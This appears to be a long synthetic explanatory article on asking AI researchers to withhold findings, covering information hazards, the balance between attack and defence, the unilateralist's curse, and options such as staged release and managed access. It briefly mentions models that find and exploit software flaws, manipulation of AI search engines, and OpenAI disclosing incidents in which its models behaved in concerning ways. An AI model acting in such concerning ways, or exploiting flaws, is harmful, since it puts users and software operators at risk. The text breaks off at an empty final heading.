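# Asking AI researchers to withhold results, and what publicity does to the request

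## What a request to withhold a result is

A withholding request is a request that a researcher, team or laboratory not publish a research finding, or publish it late, in part or only to some readers. In artificial intelligence (AI), people who make such requests tend to fear that the finding will help developers build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe, or that it will help somebody carry out an attack or a crime.

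A private request goes only to the holder of the result, by message, phone call or meeting. A public call is a request that outsiders can read, such as an open letter, a forum post or a press statement. Neither obliges the holder to comply. The holder may agree, refuse, or offer a compromise, such as publishing in steps (staged release) or giving the full material only to vetted applicants (managed access).

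Such a request goes against the publication norms of AI research, the shared expectations about what researchers publish, when, and in how much detail. These norms long favoured openness, even inside companies. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, described how technology firms spent a decade hiring academics by promising they could keep publishing their breakthroughs. That promise has since weakened at the largest companies, which affects what they can still be asked to withhold.

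### Decisions, orders and pauses

Much of the withholding that reaches the news is the holder's own decision. OpenAI released a smaller version of its language model GPT-2 first and the full one later. From GPT-3 onwards it kept secret its training procedures and the models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations, so that defenders could prepare for its skill at finding security flaws, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026). Safety may not be the only motive in such cases. Bloomberg's report, which appeared in Ukrainian as iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, said that Anthropic was also short of computing power and that Mythos was expensive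 to run.

These cases concern models rather than findings, and a company can release either without the other. It can publish what it learned in building a model but keep the model private, or sell the model to anyone and keep the method secret.

A request, unlike a legal order, does not bind the holder of a result. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with US export controls. The distinction is less clear when the party that asks could also compel. In June, Fortune (2026) wrote that the Trump administration had "asked" OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-approved partners, and that OpenAI complied but objected to the practice as a long-term default. A month later, Nolan wrote in the same magazine that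 OpenAI was "forced" to delay the full rollout. Both words are defensible, because a company that has just seen a rival suspend two models will treat an official's request differently from a professor's.

Calls to pause AI development are the easiest to mistake for withholding requests, because the same people often sympathise with both. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has 31,810 signatures, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) explained that this did not mean a ban on all AI research and development. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a shorter statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support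 an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Neither the letter nor the statement contains a request to withhold results.

Pausing training and withholding results are independent choices. A laboratory can stop training large models and still publish everything it knows, or publish nothing while it trains at full speed and its own staff use every finding. Secrecy can hinder a pause, since rivals will want proof that the others have stopped. The 2023 signatories wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable", and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the 2026 signatories whom thezvi quotes, wanted to start with stronger transparency about frontier training. Still, someone who wants AI to advance more slowly has an obvious reason to ask a university group to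 withhold a new training method, because every laboratory could copy it once it was published.

Recent warnings from inside the companies also concern development rather than publication. Mills (2026) reported them in November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*, some of the insiders argued that new training should stop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a stronger measure, an international agreement that would make specified categories of AI research illegal. It offers an admittedly speculative estimate that effort on frontier research would then fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

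### What the request is about

Suppose an engineer asks a doctoral student to hold back a paper on a software flaw until the manufacturer has repaired it. The engineer is asking one person for one thing, and can check later whether the student did it. An appeal to a whole field tries to change the publication norm, so no particular person can comply with it, and it is hard to check whether the field has. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came close to making such an appeal in 2023. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, he told The Verge that his company had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, and predicted that within a few years everyone would see open-sourcing AI as unwise.

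A capability finding is a result that helps people build more powerful AI systems. The standard example is *Attention Is All You Need*, the Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design that modern language models are based on. Albergotti credits the paper's wide circulation with speeding up the development of these models, including OpenAI's.

A misuse-relevant finding is a result that helps people do harm, with AI or with what AI has found. One example is an unrepaired flaw that an AI system has discovered in a popular web browser. According to iPress, Anthropic's testers found that Mythos could discover and exploit flaws in every major browser and operating system when told to.

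Some findings belong in both groups, since a technique that makes a model better at programming may also make it better at breaking into computers. The distinction is still useful because the people to worry about are different. A new training method is useful mainly to organisations that can afford to train large models, while anyone who can follow a description of an unrepaired browser flaw can exploit it.

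### How information can be hazardous

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards by how the information travels, and five of his categories matter for withholding requests. A school exam can illustrate all five.

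- **Data hazard:** specific data create the risk. The answer sheet is the plain case.
- **Idea hazard:** a general idea creates the risk, even without the details. A pupil who hears that the teacher reuses old questions can work out the rest.
- **Attention hazard:** the harm comes from drawing notice to something already available. The old exam papers have stood in the school library for years, and a sign forbidding pupils to read them sends pupils to the shelf.
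- **Template hazard:** an example creates the risk because others copy it. An admired older pupil who crams the night before and passes gives the younger ones a bad model.
- **Signalling hazard:** what people say or do gives away something hidden about them, and that creates the risk. A pupil who asks how many questions he can skip and still pass has told the teacher how much he has revised.

The difference between data and ideas matters when someone offers to publish only part of a result. Leaving out the code and exact settings removes data, but readers still learn that the method works. Bostrom notes that merely showing something is possible can make it more likely that someone else will replicate it. His template hazard covers organisations as well as people. A detailed account of how one laboratory runs its training projects could give a rival a template even if it contained no new science.

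The request itself can create attention and signalling hazards. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. When suppression spreads what it was meant to hide, this is called the Streisand effect. A request also reveals something about whoever makes it. If a well-known laboratory asks for silence about a student's paper, readers learn which line of work that laboratory takes seriously.

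Bostrom's typology names the kinds of harm that information can cause, but he expressly left aside how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of information. A finding that fits one of his categories may therefore still be well worth publishing. One category, the competitiveness hazard, has little to do with public safety. It is the risk that a competitor grows stronger by learning what one knows. Judging by the available reporting, concern about competitors explains more of the recent silence in AI than fear of misuse does.

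### How AI results come out

The quickest way for researchers to reach readers is to post a preprint, a paper put on a public server without waiting for peer review. The main server in the field, arXiv, screens submissions but does not referee them. It can tighten its rules. For example, *AI, libraries, and literacy*, an article about a medical library journal's policy on AI, mentions that arXiv suspended review articles in computer science in early 2026 amid a surge of low-quality manuscripts. That rule applies to surveys of existing work, so it does not cover new results, whether dangerous or harmless.

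Conferences matter more than journals in computer science. They send papers to reviewers, who mostly judge whether the work is new and sound. This takes months, and the authors have often put a preprint online before it ends.

Companies also publish on their own websites, in blog posts and in system cards or model cards, which describe how a developer tested a model and what risks it found. The developer largely controls the timing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a card and still had not published one when Fortune (2025) wrote about the missing card on 9 April. OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool.

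An employee of a large laboratory usually needs the employer's consent to take any of these routes, and that consent has become harder to get. In 2023 Google told its researchers that they could release AI papers only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in products, Fox Business reported, citing the Washington Post. A year later Albergotti reported that the top firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

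The most detailed account concerns Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. In spring 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces that passage, along with one researcher's remark that they could not imagine the laboratory publishing the transformer papers now. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company reportedly also held back work that showed Google's own models performing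 poorly, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. These accounts all rely on a single newspaper report, but it fits what other reporters had found in 2023 and 2024.

A company's right of approval can extend to outsiders' work. In October 2026 RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, relaying Reuters, reported that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve the reports of new independent evaluators, who test its models for dangers. OpenAI said that it does not insist on editing whole texts but usually removes confidential information. An evaluator under such terms is not free to publish its findings on its own, so a request sent only to the evaluator may not reach everyone who decides whether to publish.

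### Whether laboratories publish less

Counts of papers suggest that industry has retreated modestly from publishing AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry funded less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020, and that the share has since fallen by about a seventh. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences up to 2024 and finds that the share of empirical papers with an industry author has declined notably since peaking between 2018 and 2021. The remaining industry papers document their methods better than earlier ones did, perhaps because they are essentially academic work. Neither decline proves secrecy, since these shares also fall when universities publish more.

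Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reported in July 2026 that John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues had examined 317 AI companies valued at over $1 billion and found that 166 had never led a research paper. The 317 companies together led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025. The study has not passed peer review. It covers private companies, so it excludes Google and Meta, and many of the companies it includes may sell products without doing much research. It also cannot show that these companies once published more.

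The change is easier to see in what companies disclose about their best models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models are the least transparent, with little information about how their developers trained them, according to Anews. But the same companies have become more forthcoming about how their models behave. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its research its Claude models now lead, and OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* noted that OpenAI did this voluntarily, since there is no industry-wide disclosure standard.

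A large company may already have withheld a worrying capability finding for commercial reasons. It may also withhold results about a model's weaknesses for the same reasons, though many outsiders would like to read them. A request is more likely to change the outcome when it goes to a university group, a small company or an independent researcher, who may have no approval process.

An AI researcher can finish a paper in the afternoon and post it as a preprint the same evening. Unless a co-author, a funder or an employer has a say, only the researcher can decide to withhold it. By contrast, when a journal controls first publication, a worried reader can write to its editor, who has weeks to consult others. After a preprint is posted, the reader can only ask for the removal of a paper that others may already have copied.

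## Judging whether a finding is worth a request

Someone deciding whether to ask a researcher to withhold a result can consider how much it adds to what a capable reader already has, whether it helps defence more than attack, how soon others would find it, and how many people already have it. The paper and some knowledge of the field usually give a rough idea of the first two. Finding out who else has the result means asking around, which can spread the news, so it makes sense to leave that until last.

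### What the finding adds

A paper most helps readers who are skilled enough to apply its findings but not skilled enough to discover them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) called this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone" in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Its upper end is very high for a discovery that only a handful of the world's best scientists could make, and its lower end is very low for a ready-made attack program that almost anyone can run.

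One publication often contains several kinds of knowledge, each of which helps different people. A strong scientific insight mostly helps capable teams that would otherwise have just missed it. Code helps weaker teams, because strong ones can rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights help people who cannot pay for the training. Someone worried about amateur criminals should therefore look hardest at the code and weights, while someone worried that a large laboratory will build a more powerful model should look hardest at the insight.

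Authors sometimes answer this question in the paper. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studied how people can manipulate AI search engines through posts on public platforms. It argued that its findings would tell manipulators little new, since companies already sell such services. The paper included the measurements but left out the templates for generating the posts, which would have helped people with no experience of this kind of manipulation.

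*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is a harder case. It found that people with limited bioscience training can perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks when they use language models. The authors called this a potential attention hazard and published aggregate results without operational detail. A would-be attacker could still learn from the headline alone that a chatbot is worth trying. But anyone planning an attack in 2026 would probably have tried one anyway, and biosecurity officials needed the evidence.

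Even a brief description of research can give someone an idea. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described tests by ARC Evals, a group that tested language models for dangerous abilities and has since become METR. The creator of Auto-GPT, an early program that let a language model pursue a goal by itself, told the group that this description had inspired him, according to ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work*. The group thought a similar project would soon have appeared anyway, since other developers had independently built a comparable tool, LangChain.

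### Whether it helps defence more than attack

In international relations, the "offence-defence balance" means how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe applied the term to knowledge, asking whether publishing a piece of research would do more to promote harm or prevent it.

How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. How much defenders gain depends on the same two things, and also on how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and what it would take to get everyone to adopt it.

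There is a reasonable argument for publishing a software flaw once the manufacturer has had time to repair it. The manufacturer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Secrecy also protects users less, because attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves.

In some fields, publishing a finding can help attackers more than defenders. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key locks, which let one key open every door in a building. He acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of replacing the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The imbalance is greater in nuclear engineering, because a blueprint for a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

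Shevlane and Dafoe argued that many AI findings are more like flaws in locks than flaws in software, because the weaknesses they expose are hard to patch. AI automates things that people normally do, so the weakness it exploits may be an ordinary social habit. In their example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, which no manufacturer can change.

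Automatic detection offers only limited protection. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news articles, to study the threat and develop a detector. When the team filtered out the articles that the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector had trained on many of them. Screening telephone calls for artificial voices could also require surveillance of everyone's calls.

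Both sides of the dispute over GPT-2 drew on an analogy with computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, cited the same field to justify publishing his team's model immediately, arguing that researchers need such tools to guard against them. Shevlane and Dafoe answered that a defensive benefit has to be shown for the particular technology. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would.

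Their argument rests on examples and reasoning rather than measurement. It covers deliberate misuse but leaves out the wider scientific and economic benefits of publishing, so a finding could fail their test and still deserve publication. Researchers still have few tools for measuring these effects. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, found no public benchmark of whether such systems, doing research by themselves, help attackers or defenders more.

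The distinction between the two kinds of weakness is still useful. If an AI system finds a flaw in a browser, the software model fits, because the browser's maker can repair it. The model doesn't fit a general method for making AI systems better at finding flaws, because no single patch would protect against it. Security researchers commonly give a manufacturer about 90 days before they publish. That deadline allows time for a repair, so it makes very little sense when nobody expects a defence.

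Readers can also check whether a paper offers defenders anything they can use. Researchers who say that publication will help defenders should be able to show where in the paper that help is. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In 31 of them, the researchers recognised that attackers could use their work. Only seven of those 31 included a concrete countermeasure, such as reporting the vulnerabilities, restricting access or giving defenders advice specific to language models. Another nine offered only generic advice.

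### The case for sharing what models can do

Capability findings call for different reasoning, because the main fear is that they will speed up progress, and there may be no attacker. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) makes a detailed case for openness about one kind of capability finding. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped start ARC Evals, wanted the organization to share its tests, their results and its observations about what language model agents do well and badly. An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it act step by step. He was also willing to share small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results. He was not arguing for publishing new ways to train models.

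Christiano's main premise is that people handle AI more safely when they know what it can do. Developers who underestimate a model will spend too little on security, and governments respond to demonstrated abilities. Even a cautious developer can fail if it wrongly believes that a model cannot tell a test from real use. He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

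A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that companies might compete for the best score on a test of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. A member of the ARC Evals team replied that the group had so far published only how many agents completed each task. The group, now called METR, has since become much more open, and publishes estimates of how long a task named models can complete. It is hard to tell whether this has encouraged competition, since companies had plenty of other scores to compete on.

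Christiano next assumes that sharing such information speeds up progress only a little. The people most eager to build larger models were already running short of chips, money and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would add less and less. They also knew the models from daily use, so published results mostly informed outsiders. He estimated the benefits at five to ten times the harm from acceleration, and called this a "wild guess".

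*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI company Conjecture, had attacked this kind of reasoning earlier in 2023. Conjecture and Christiano drew opposite lessons from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Christiano pointed out that people discovered the technique independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release. Conjecture noted that it stayed within a small circle around a text game, AI Dungeon, for a few years, and that laboratories began training models to use it once it was public.

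Both accounts can be true, because a technique may be easy to discover and still spread slowly until somebody publicises it. If so, publicity matters more than Christiano allowed. He attributed the slow spread to the fact that few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. The disagreement is therefore about whether publicity or better models made the technique popular, and neither essay settles that.

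Christiano also argued that speeding up AI now partly slows it later. If existing models could do much more with better software around them, a burst of investment could suddenly exploit this "overhang". Using it up early leaves less for that burst. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, when a day of safety work would be worth about twice as much. On those numbers, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now. But he was sympathetic to estimates of the later slowdown from 0 to 0.9 days, which range from a clear loss to a clear gain.

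Conjecture replied that using up an overhang is the same as discovering new capabilities faster. A commenter on Christiano's essay added that early work on agents teaches developers how to get more out of later models. Nobody in these exchanges had a measurement of how much time is regained later.

The most disputed premise was that language model agents are an unusually safe form of AI because they work through steps that people can read. The commenter habryka expected developers to train agents on whole tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards success and can produce behaviour that is hard to audit. Developers have since relied heavily on this training, and another comment cited odd passages in the written reasoning of DeepSeek's model. Models still write out much of their reasoning, though, and one participant cited evidence that written reasoning and tool use had become more valuable,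 as Christiano had predicted.

People can support sharing test results without accepting that premise. Habryka rejected it but still thought sharing was good overall, and Christiano agreed that valuing public knowledge of capabilities was reason enough. Another commenter worried that secrecy among safety researchers could backfire by leaving them uninformed while the people building the models talk freely. Many safety researchers had not expected programs like Auto-GPT.

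Finally, Christiano argued that keeping the public ignorant could also end in catastrophe, so silence is not the safe default. He believed that most researchers concerned with AI safety agreed with him. ARC Evals was less confident, but its best guess was that fuller publication would reduce risk. It still removed complete transcripts and detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses from its August 2023 report because some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns.

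A request to withhold test results on an existing model needs a stronger reason than a request to withhold a new training method, because governments and the public need the information in those results. Publishing a training method mostly helps competitors catch up.

### How soon others would find it

Researchers often say that somebody else will publish the same thing soon. Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that publication does less damage if attackers would discover the knowledge themselves, but they thought the prospect of another research group publishing it should not count. In their view, a researcher should instead ask what the whole field ought to decide. Conjecture made a similar point about capability research, saying that small accelerations add up if everyone excuses their own because others would have caused it.

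This is good advice for someone setting a publication norm, but a person considering a single request cannot follow it completely. If another group will post the same result next month, persuading the first group to stay silent gains a month. That may be long enough to fix a browser, but not to teach the public to distrust familiar voices on the phone. The requester needs to compare the likely delay with the time a defence would take.

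The delay is hard to estimate, and people who have just made a discovery may be poor judges of how obvious it is. Repeated independent discoveries, as with chain-of-thought prompting, suggest that the delay will be short, and so does cheap replication. Two master's students at Brown University wanted to show that partial publication was futile, so they rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full model.

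A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that the key question is "what would people try anyway?" Testing a dangerous kind of agent in a controlled setting is an improvement if users are about to build it anyway, but building a better version than anyone would have attempted may not be. The commenter also warned of a trap in which every major laboratory builds something because it expects the others to.

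People also disagree about whether a small speedup from a capability finding grows into a large one later. Conjecture said it does and illustrated this with an exponential curve. Critics in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* replied that exponential growth doesn't imply this. If capability C grows at a rate proportional to itself, dC/dt = kC, then a finding that raises C by a fraction *a* brings every later level forward by the same amount of time, ln(1 + *a*)/k. As a hypothetical example, if capability doubled every year and a finding added 5%, every later milestone would arrive about 26 days sooner, which is how long the rest of the field would have needed to gain that 5%.

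Conjecture's conclusion might hold if growth is faster than exponential, as one commenter conceded. If growth is slower than that, a requester can estimate the harm from acceleration by asking how long the field would take to make the same progress without the paper.

METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* describes a related test that the group set for its own work when it was still called ARC Evals. The group would impose risks on society only if they were small compared with those that AI developers impose, and if the benefits were proportionate. The comparison is weak in that it permits more risk when developers behave more recklessly, but the benefit requirement keeps this from becoming a general excuse.

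### How many people already hold it

If thirty people hold a finding, it stays private only if all thirty stay silent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this requirement leads to too much publication even if every holder wants what is best for everyone. Each holder's estimate of the value of publishing contains some error. The person who most overestimates the benefit publishes, and the others cannot undo that by staying silent.

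In one model, publishing a result has a true value V, and each of the N people who hold the result estimates V with an independent random error. Each publishes if their estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one holder publishes is 1 − F(−V)^N. If publishing is harmful, with V = −1, and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that someone publishes by mistake is about 16% with one holder and about 50% with four.

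Suppose, for simplicity, that n holders of a finding decide independently whether to publish it, and each publishes with probability p during the period that matters. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table compares p = 0.1, without a request, with p = 0.05, after a request that reaches every holder and halves the chance that each will publish.

| Holders | No request (p = 0.1) | Request halves p (p = 0.05) |
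|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% |

If a request makes every holder half as likely to publish, it still achieves a good deal when there are ten holders, but with thirty, publication remains likely. A request that reaches only some of the holders achieves much less. If one holder out of ten promises complete silence and the other nine never hear of the request, the chance of publication falls only from 65% to 61%. An appeal to a whole field, such as the 2024 appeal to stop publishing AI research, at least tries to reach everyone.

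The 65% figure assumes that the ten holders decide independently, but researchers in one field read the same papers and talk to each other, so their judgements tend to agree. In the extreme case, where all ten would make the same decision, the chance of publication is 10% rather than 65%. Holders can also push each other to publish. A rumour that one group is about to publish may make the others hurry to claim credit, and once one has published, the rest have little reason to wait.

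The formula also keeps n, the number of holders, fixed, but a request can change it. A clumsy request that halves p but raises the number of holders from ten to thirty increases the chance of publication from 65% to 79%.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed several remedies. Holders can share their reasoning, although this may spread the very information in dispute. They can vote and respect the result, or imagine how a vote would go. They can also require a larger apparent benefit before acting alone. In one version of the model, where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations above zero for two holders and 1 for four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the related point that people who allow for their own fallibility suffer less from the curse.

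Bostrom and colleagues themselves raised the objection that Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, conformity and fear of punishment already hold people back too much, and that anyone who wants inaction should argue from specific harms. A commenter added that Bostrom and colleagues' model assumes everyone is acting for the common good. The officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had other reasons for silence. AI researchers, by contrast, can gain jobs and credit by publishing, so they probably face less of the pressure that restrained Ellsberg's colleagues.

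The unilateralist's curse affects requesters too. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that when any one member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides. If twenty people read a draft, the one who most overrates its danger is the most likely to write to the author. Anyone considering a request should first ask one or two others who already know of the result whether they would make the request too.

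### Signs that a request is not warranted

The clearest sign that a finding is not worth a request is that the requester cannot describe anyone who could use the paper to do harm they cannot do now. "It could be misused" is too broad, because it applies to much of computer science. For a capability finding, the equivalent sign is that the requester cannot say who would make faster progress, or roughly how much faster.

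Researchers may already have removed the dangerous part of a finding. In the study of AI search engines, they withheld their templates and published mostly measurements. If they had agreed to withhold the measurements too, the companies that could fix the problem would not have seen how large it was.

Sometimes a requester objects to a paper because it is careless, exaggerated or embarrassing to their employer, rather than because it is dangerous. A critical review or published reply deals with those problems better than withholding the paper does. A company should be especially careful about making a request when the paper reveals a weakness in its own product, because it has a commercial reason to call the paper dangerous.

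A request is also hard to justify when the finding supports a claim that a system is safe. Outsiders cannot check such a claim without the evidence, and they rarely check it even now. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. Even then, most safety claims would rest on their authors' word, and withholding the methods would make them harder to test.

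## Choosing what to ask for

Someone making a withholding request can ask the researchers to add a warning to the paper, leave out some details, publish later, publish in stages, give the full material only to vetted applicants, or not publish at all. It usually makes sense to ask for the mildest of these that would deal with the danger, because the researchers are more likely to agree and other researchers lose less.

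The holder mainly stands to lose credit, priority (recognition for being first) and replication (other researchers repeating the work to check it). Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, describes how papers at major conferences bring researchers status and help them win jobs and promotions. The first author is often a junior researcher who did most of the work, so a request that looks small to a senior scientist may deprive a doctoral student of the best paper of their early career.

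### Risk statements and omitted details

The mildest request is for a risk statement, a passage in which the holder explains how people could misuse the work and what might prevent it. The holder gives up a little time and keeps all the credit, and other researchers can still replicate the work. But people who want to misuse the work can still read all of it, and the statement may give them new ideas. A risk statement is mainly worth asking for when defenders need a warning.

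A risk statement fails when it is too vague or when outsiders cannot read the reasoning behind it. In September 2019 the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a language model slightly larger than the biggest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The researchers attached a list of harms that users should avoid, including violence and environmental destruction, but acknowledged in their paper that the list had no legal force. They had also consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, who were drawing up questions for researchers in this position. One question asked them to imagine regretting the publication a year later and to explain why. The researchers answered the questions, but when Shevlane asked to see the answers, he learned that they were confidential. Anyone who asks for a risk statement should therefore ask the holder to publish it and to describe particular misusers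 rather than social problems in general.

A requester can also ask the holder to publish the finding without the parts most useful for misuse, such as code, trained weights or working examples. The holder still gets credit for the finding and for being first, but other researchers cannot fully replicate the work. Readers still learn that the method works and roughly how, which may be enough for a skilled misuser.

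Withholding part of a system fails if others can easily replace it. When Microsoft researchers released a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations, they left out a small piece of code that the model needed to produce text. Other programmers had written replacements, and one of the researchers linked to them from the project's page.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, a study of how people can manipulate AI search engines, is more careful about what it withholds. It leaves out the templates for generating posts and other tools that would make manipulation easier, but includes the test results. In one test, the researchers invented a concept and posted about it, and eight of ten search engines cited the posts within seven days. In another, they paid a marketing company $14 to publicise an invented research topic, and one search engine cited the company's material within an hour.

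They argued that these numbers would be more useful to defenders, who have to decide which problems to fix first, than to manipulators. They also reported their findings to the operators of all ten search engines, and the operators of six acknowledged the reports.

A manipulator can still learn a lot from the paper, which includes a table of companies that offer to make clients more visible in AI answers, with prices for many of them. The omission keeps the paper from being a free instruction manual, but it will not stop someone with a small budget from hiring one of these companies.

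### Delay and staged release

A researcher who agrees to a delay publishes everything, but only after a certain date or event, such as the repair of a flaw. Others can then replicate the work. The main drawback is that another group may publish first and get the credit. A researcher who worries about this could leave a dated copy of the paper with someone both sides trust, although that will not always persuade the rest of the field to share the credit.

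A misuser learns nothing from the paper during the delay unless the holder announces that it exists. The requester should state when the delay ends and who will do what before then, because a delay achieves little if nobody uses the time. Without an end date, the requester may keep asking for more time after the holder has agreed to wait three months.

In a staged release, a company can publish a small version of a model before a large one, while a university group might publish its results first, its method later and its code last. The first step publicly ties the finding to whoever made it, so a staged release usually protects their credit for being first better than a plain delay does. But people who would misuse the finding learn early that it exists and can start working from whatever is already public.

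There is no standard interval between steps. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A leak can make the interval much shorter than planned. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers before it released the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted access began.

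The holder also usually decides alone whether the last step went well enough to take the next, and who may examine the material in the meantime. Outside testers may hesitate to report unflattering results if the holder can end their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who receives a model early. A requester who doubts the holder's judgement could ask for a smaller version of this, such as a named outsider who chooses the testers.

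### Managed access

Managed access lets the holder keep the credit and lets at least some researchers replicate the work. However, the holder has to check applicants, and a small university group may not have the staff to do that. Someone who wants to misuse the work can still read the public paper and may try to obtain the rest under a false name.

Checks on who receives a model can be too loose, as they were for Grover, a 2019 fake-news generator from the University of Washington. The team gave its largest model to researchers who asked by email, and the lead author told Shevlane that he looked up each applicant's name on Google. This kept the model off public download pages for a few months, but a patient impostor could probably have obtained it.

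OpenAI was much stricter with the larger versions of GPT-2. It shared them with four research groups after "extensive negotiation", according to its own report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The partners signed a legal agreement, used the model through a secure interface, or both. Very few researchers could study the model under these rules, and some who could not get adequate access built their own.

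In 2020, OpenAI found a more flexible arrangement for its next model, GPT-3. It kept the weights on its own computers and let people send text to the model over the internet, so it could monitor how they used it, vet developers who wanted to build products with it, and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Copying GPT-3 was also expensive, since training it took over 100 times as much computation as training GPT-2.

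Managed access suits models better than findings, because a company can end someone's access to a hosted model but can't make a reader forget a method. If the dangerous part of a paper is an idea that can be explained in a paragraph, managed access works only as long as every approved reader keeps it secret.

### No publication

A researcher who agrees never to publish gives up credit, priority and the chance to have the result replicated. People who might misuse the result learn less than they would under any milder request, although rumours may still spread and another group may make the same discovery. Asking for this is most reasonable when very few people know the result, nobody expects a defence soon, and even a short summary would be dangerous.

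The holder's employer may matter here. Shevlane points out that university departments, unlike companies, have little power to block a researcher's paper. A company's power to block papers also makes its motives suspect. In 2020 Google's internal reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its academic standards, but many onlookers suspected it wanted to suppress criticism. Gebru left the company during the dispute, and the paper came out the following year.

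### A ladder of disclosure levels

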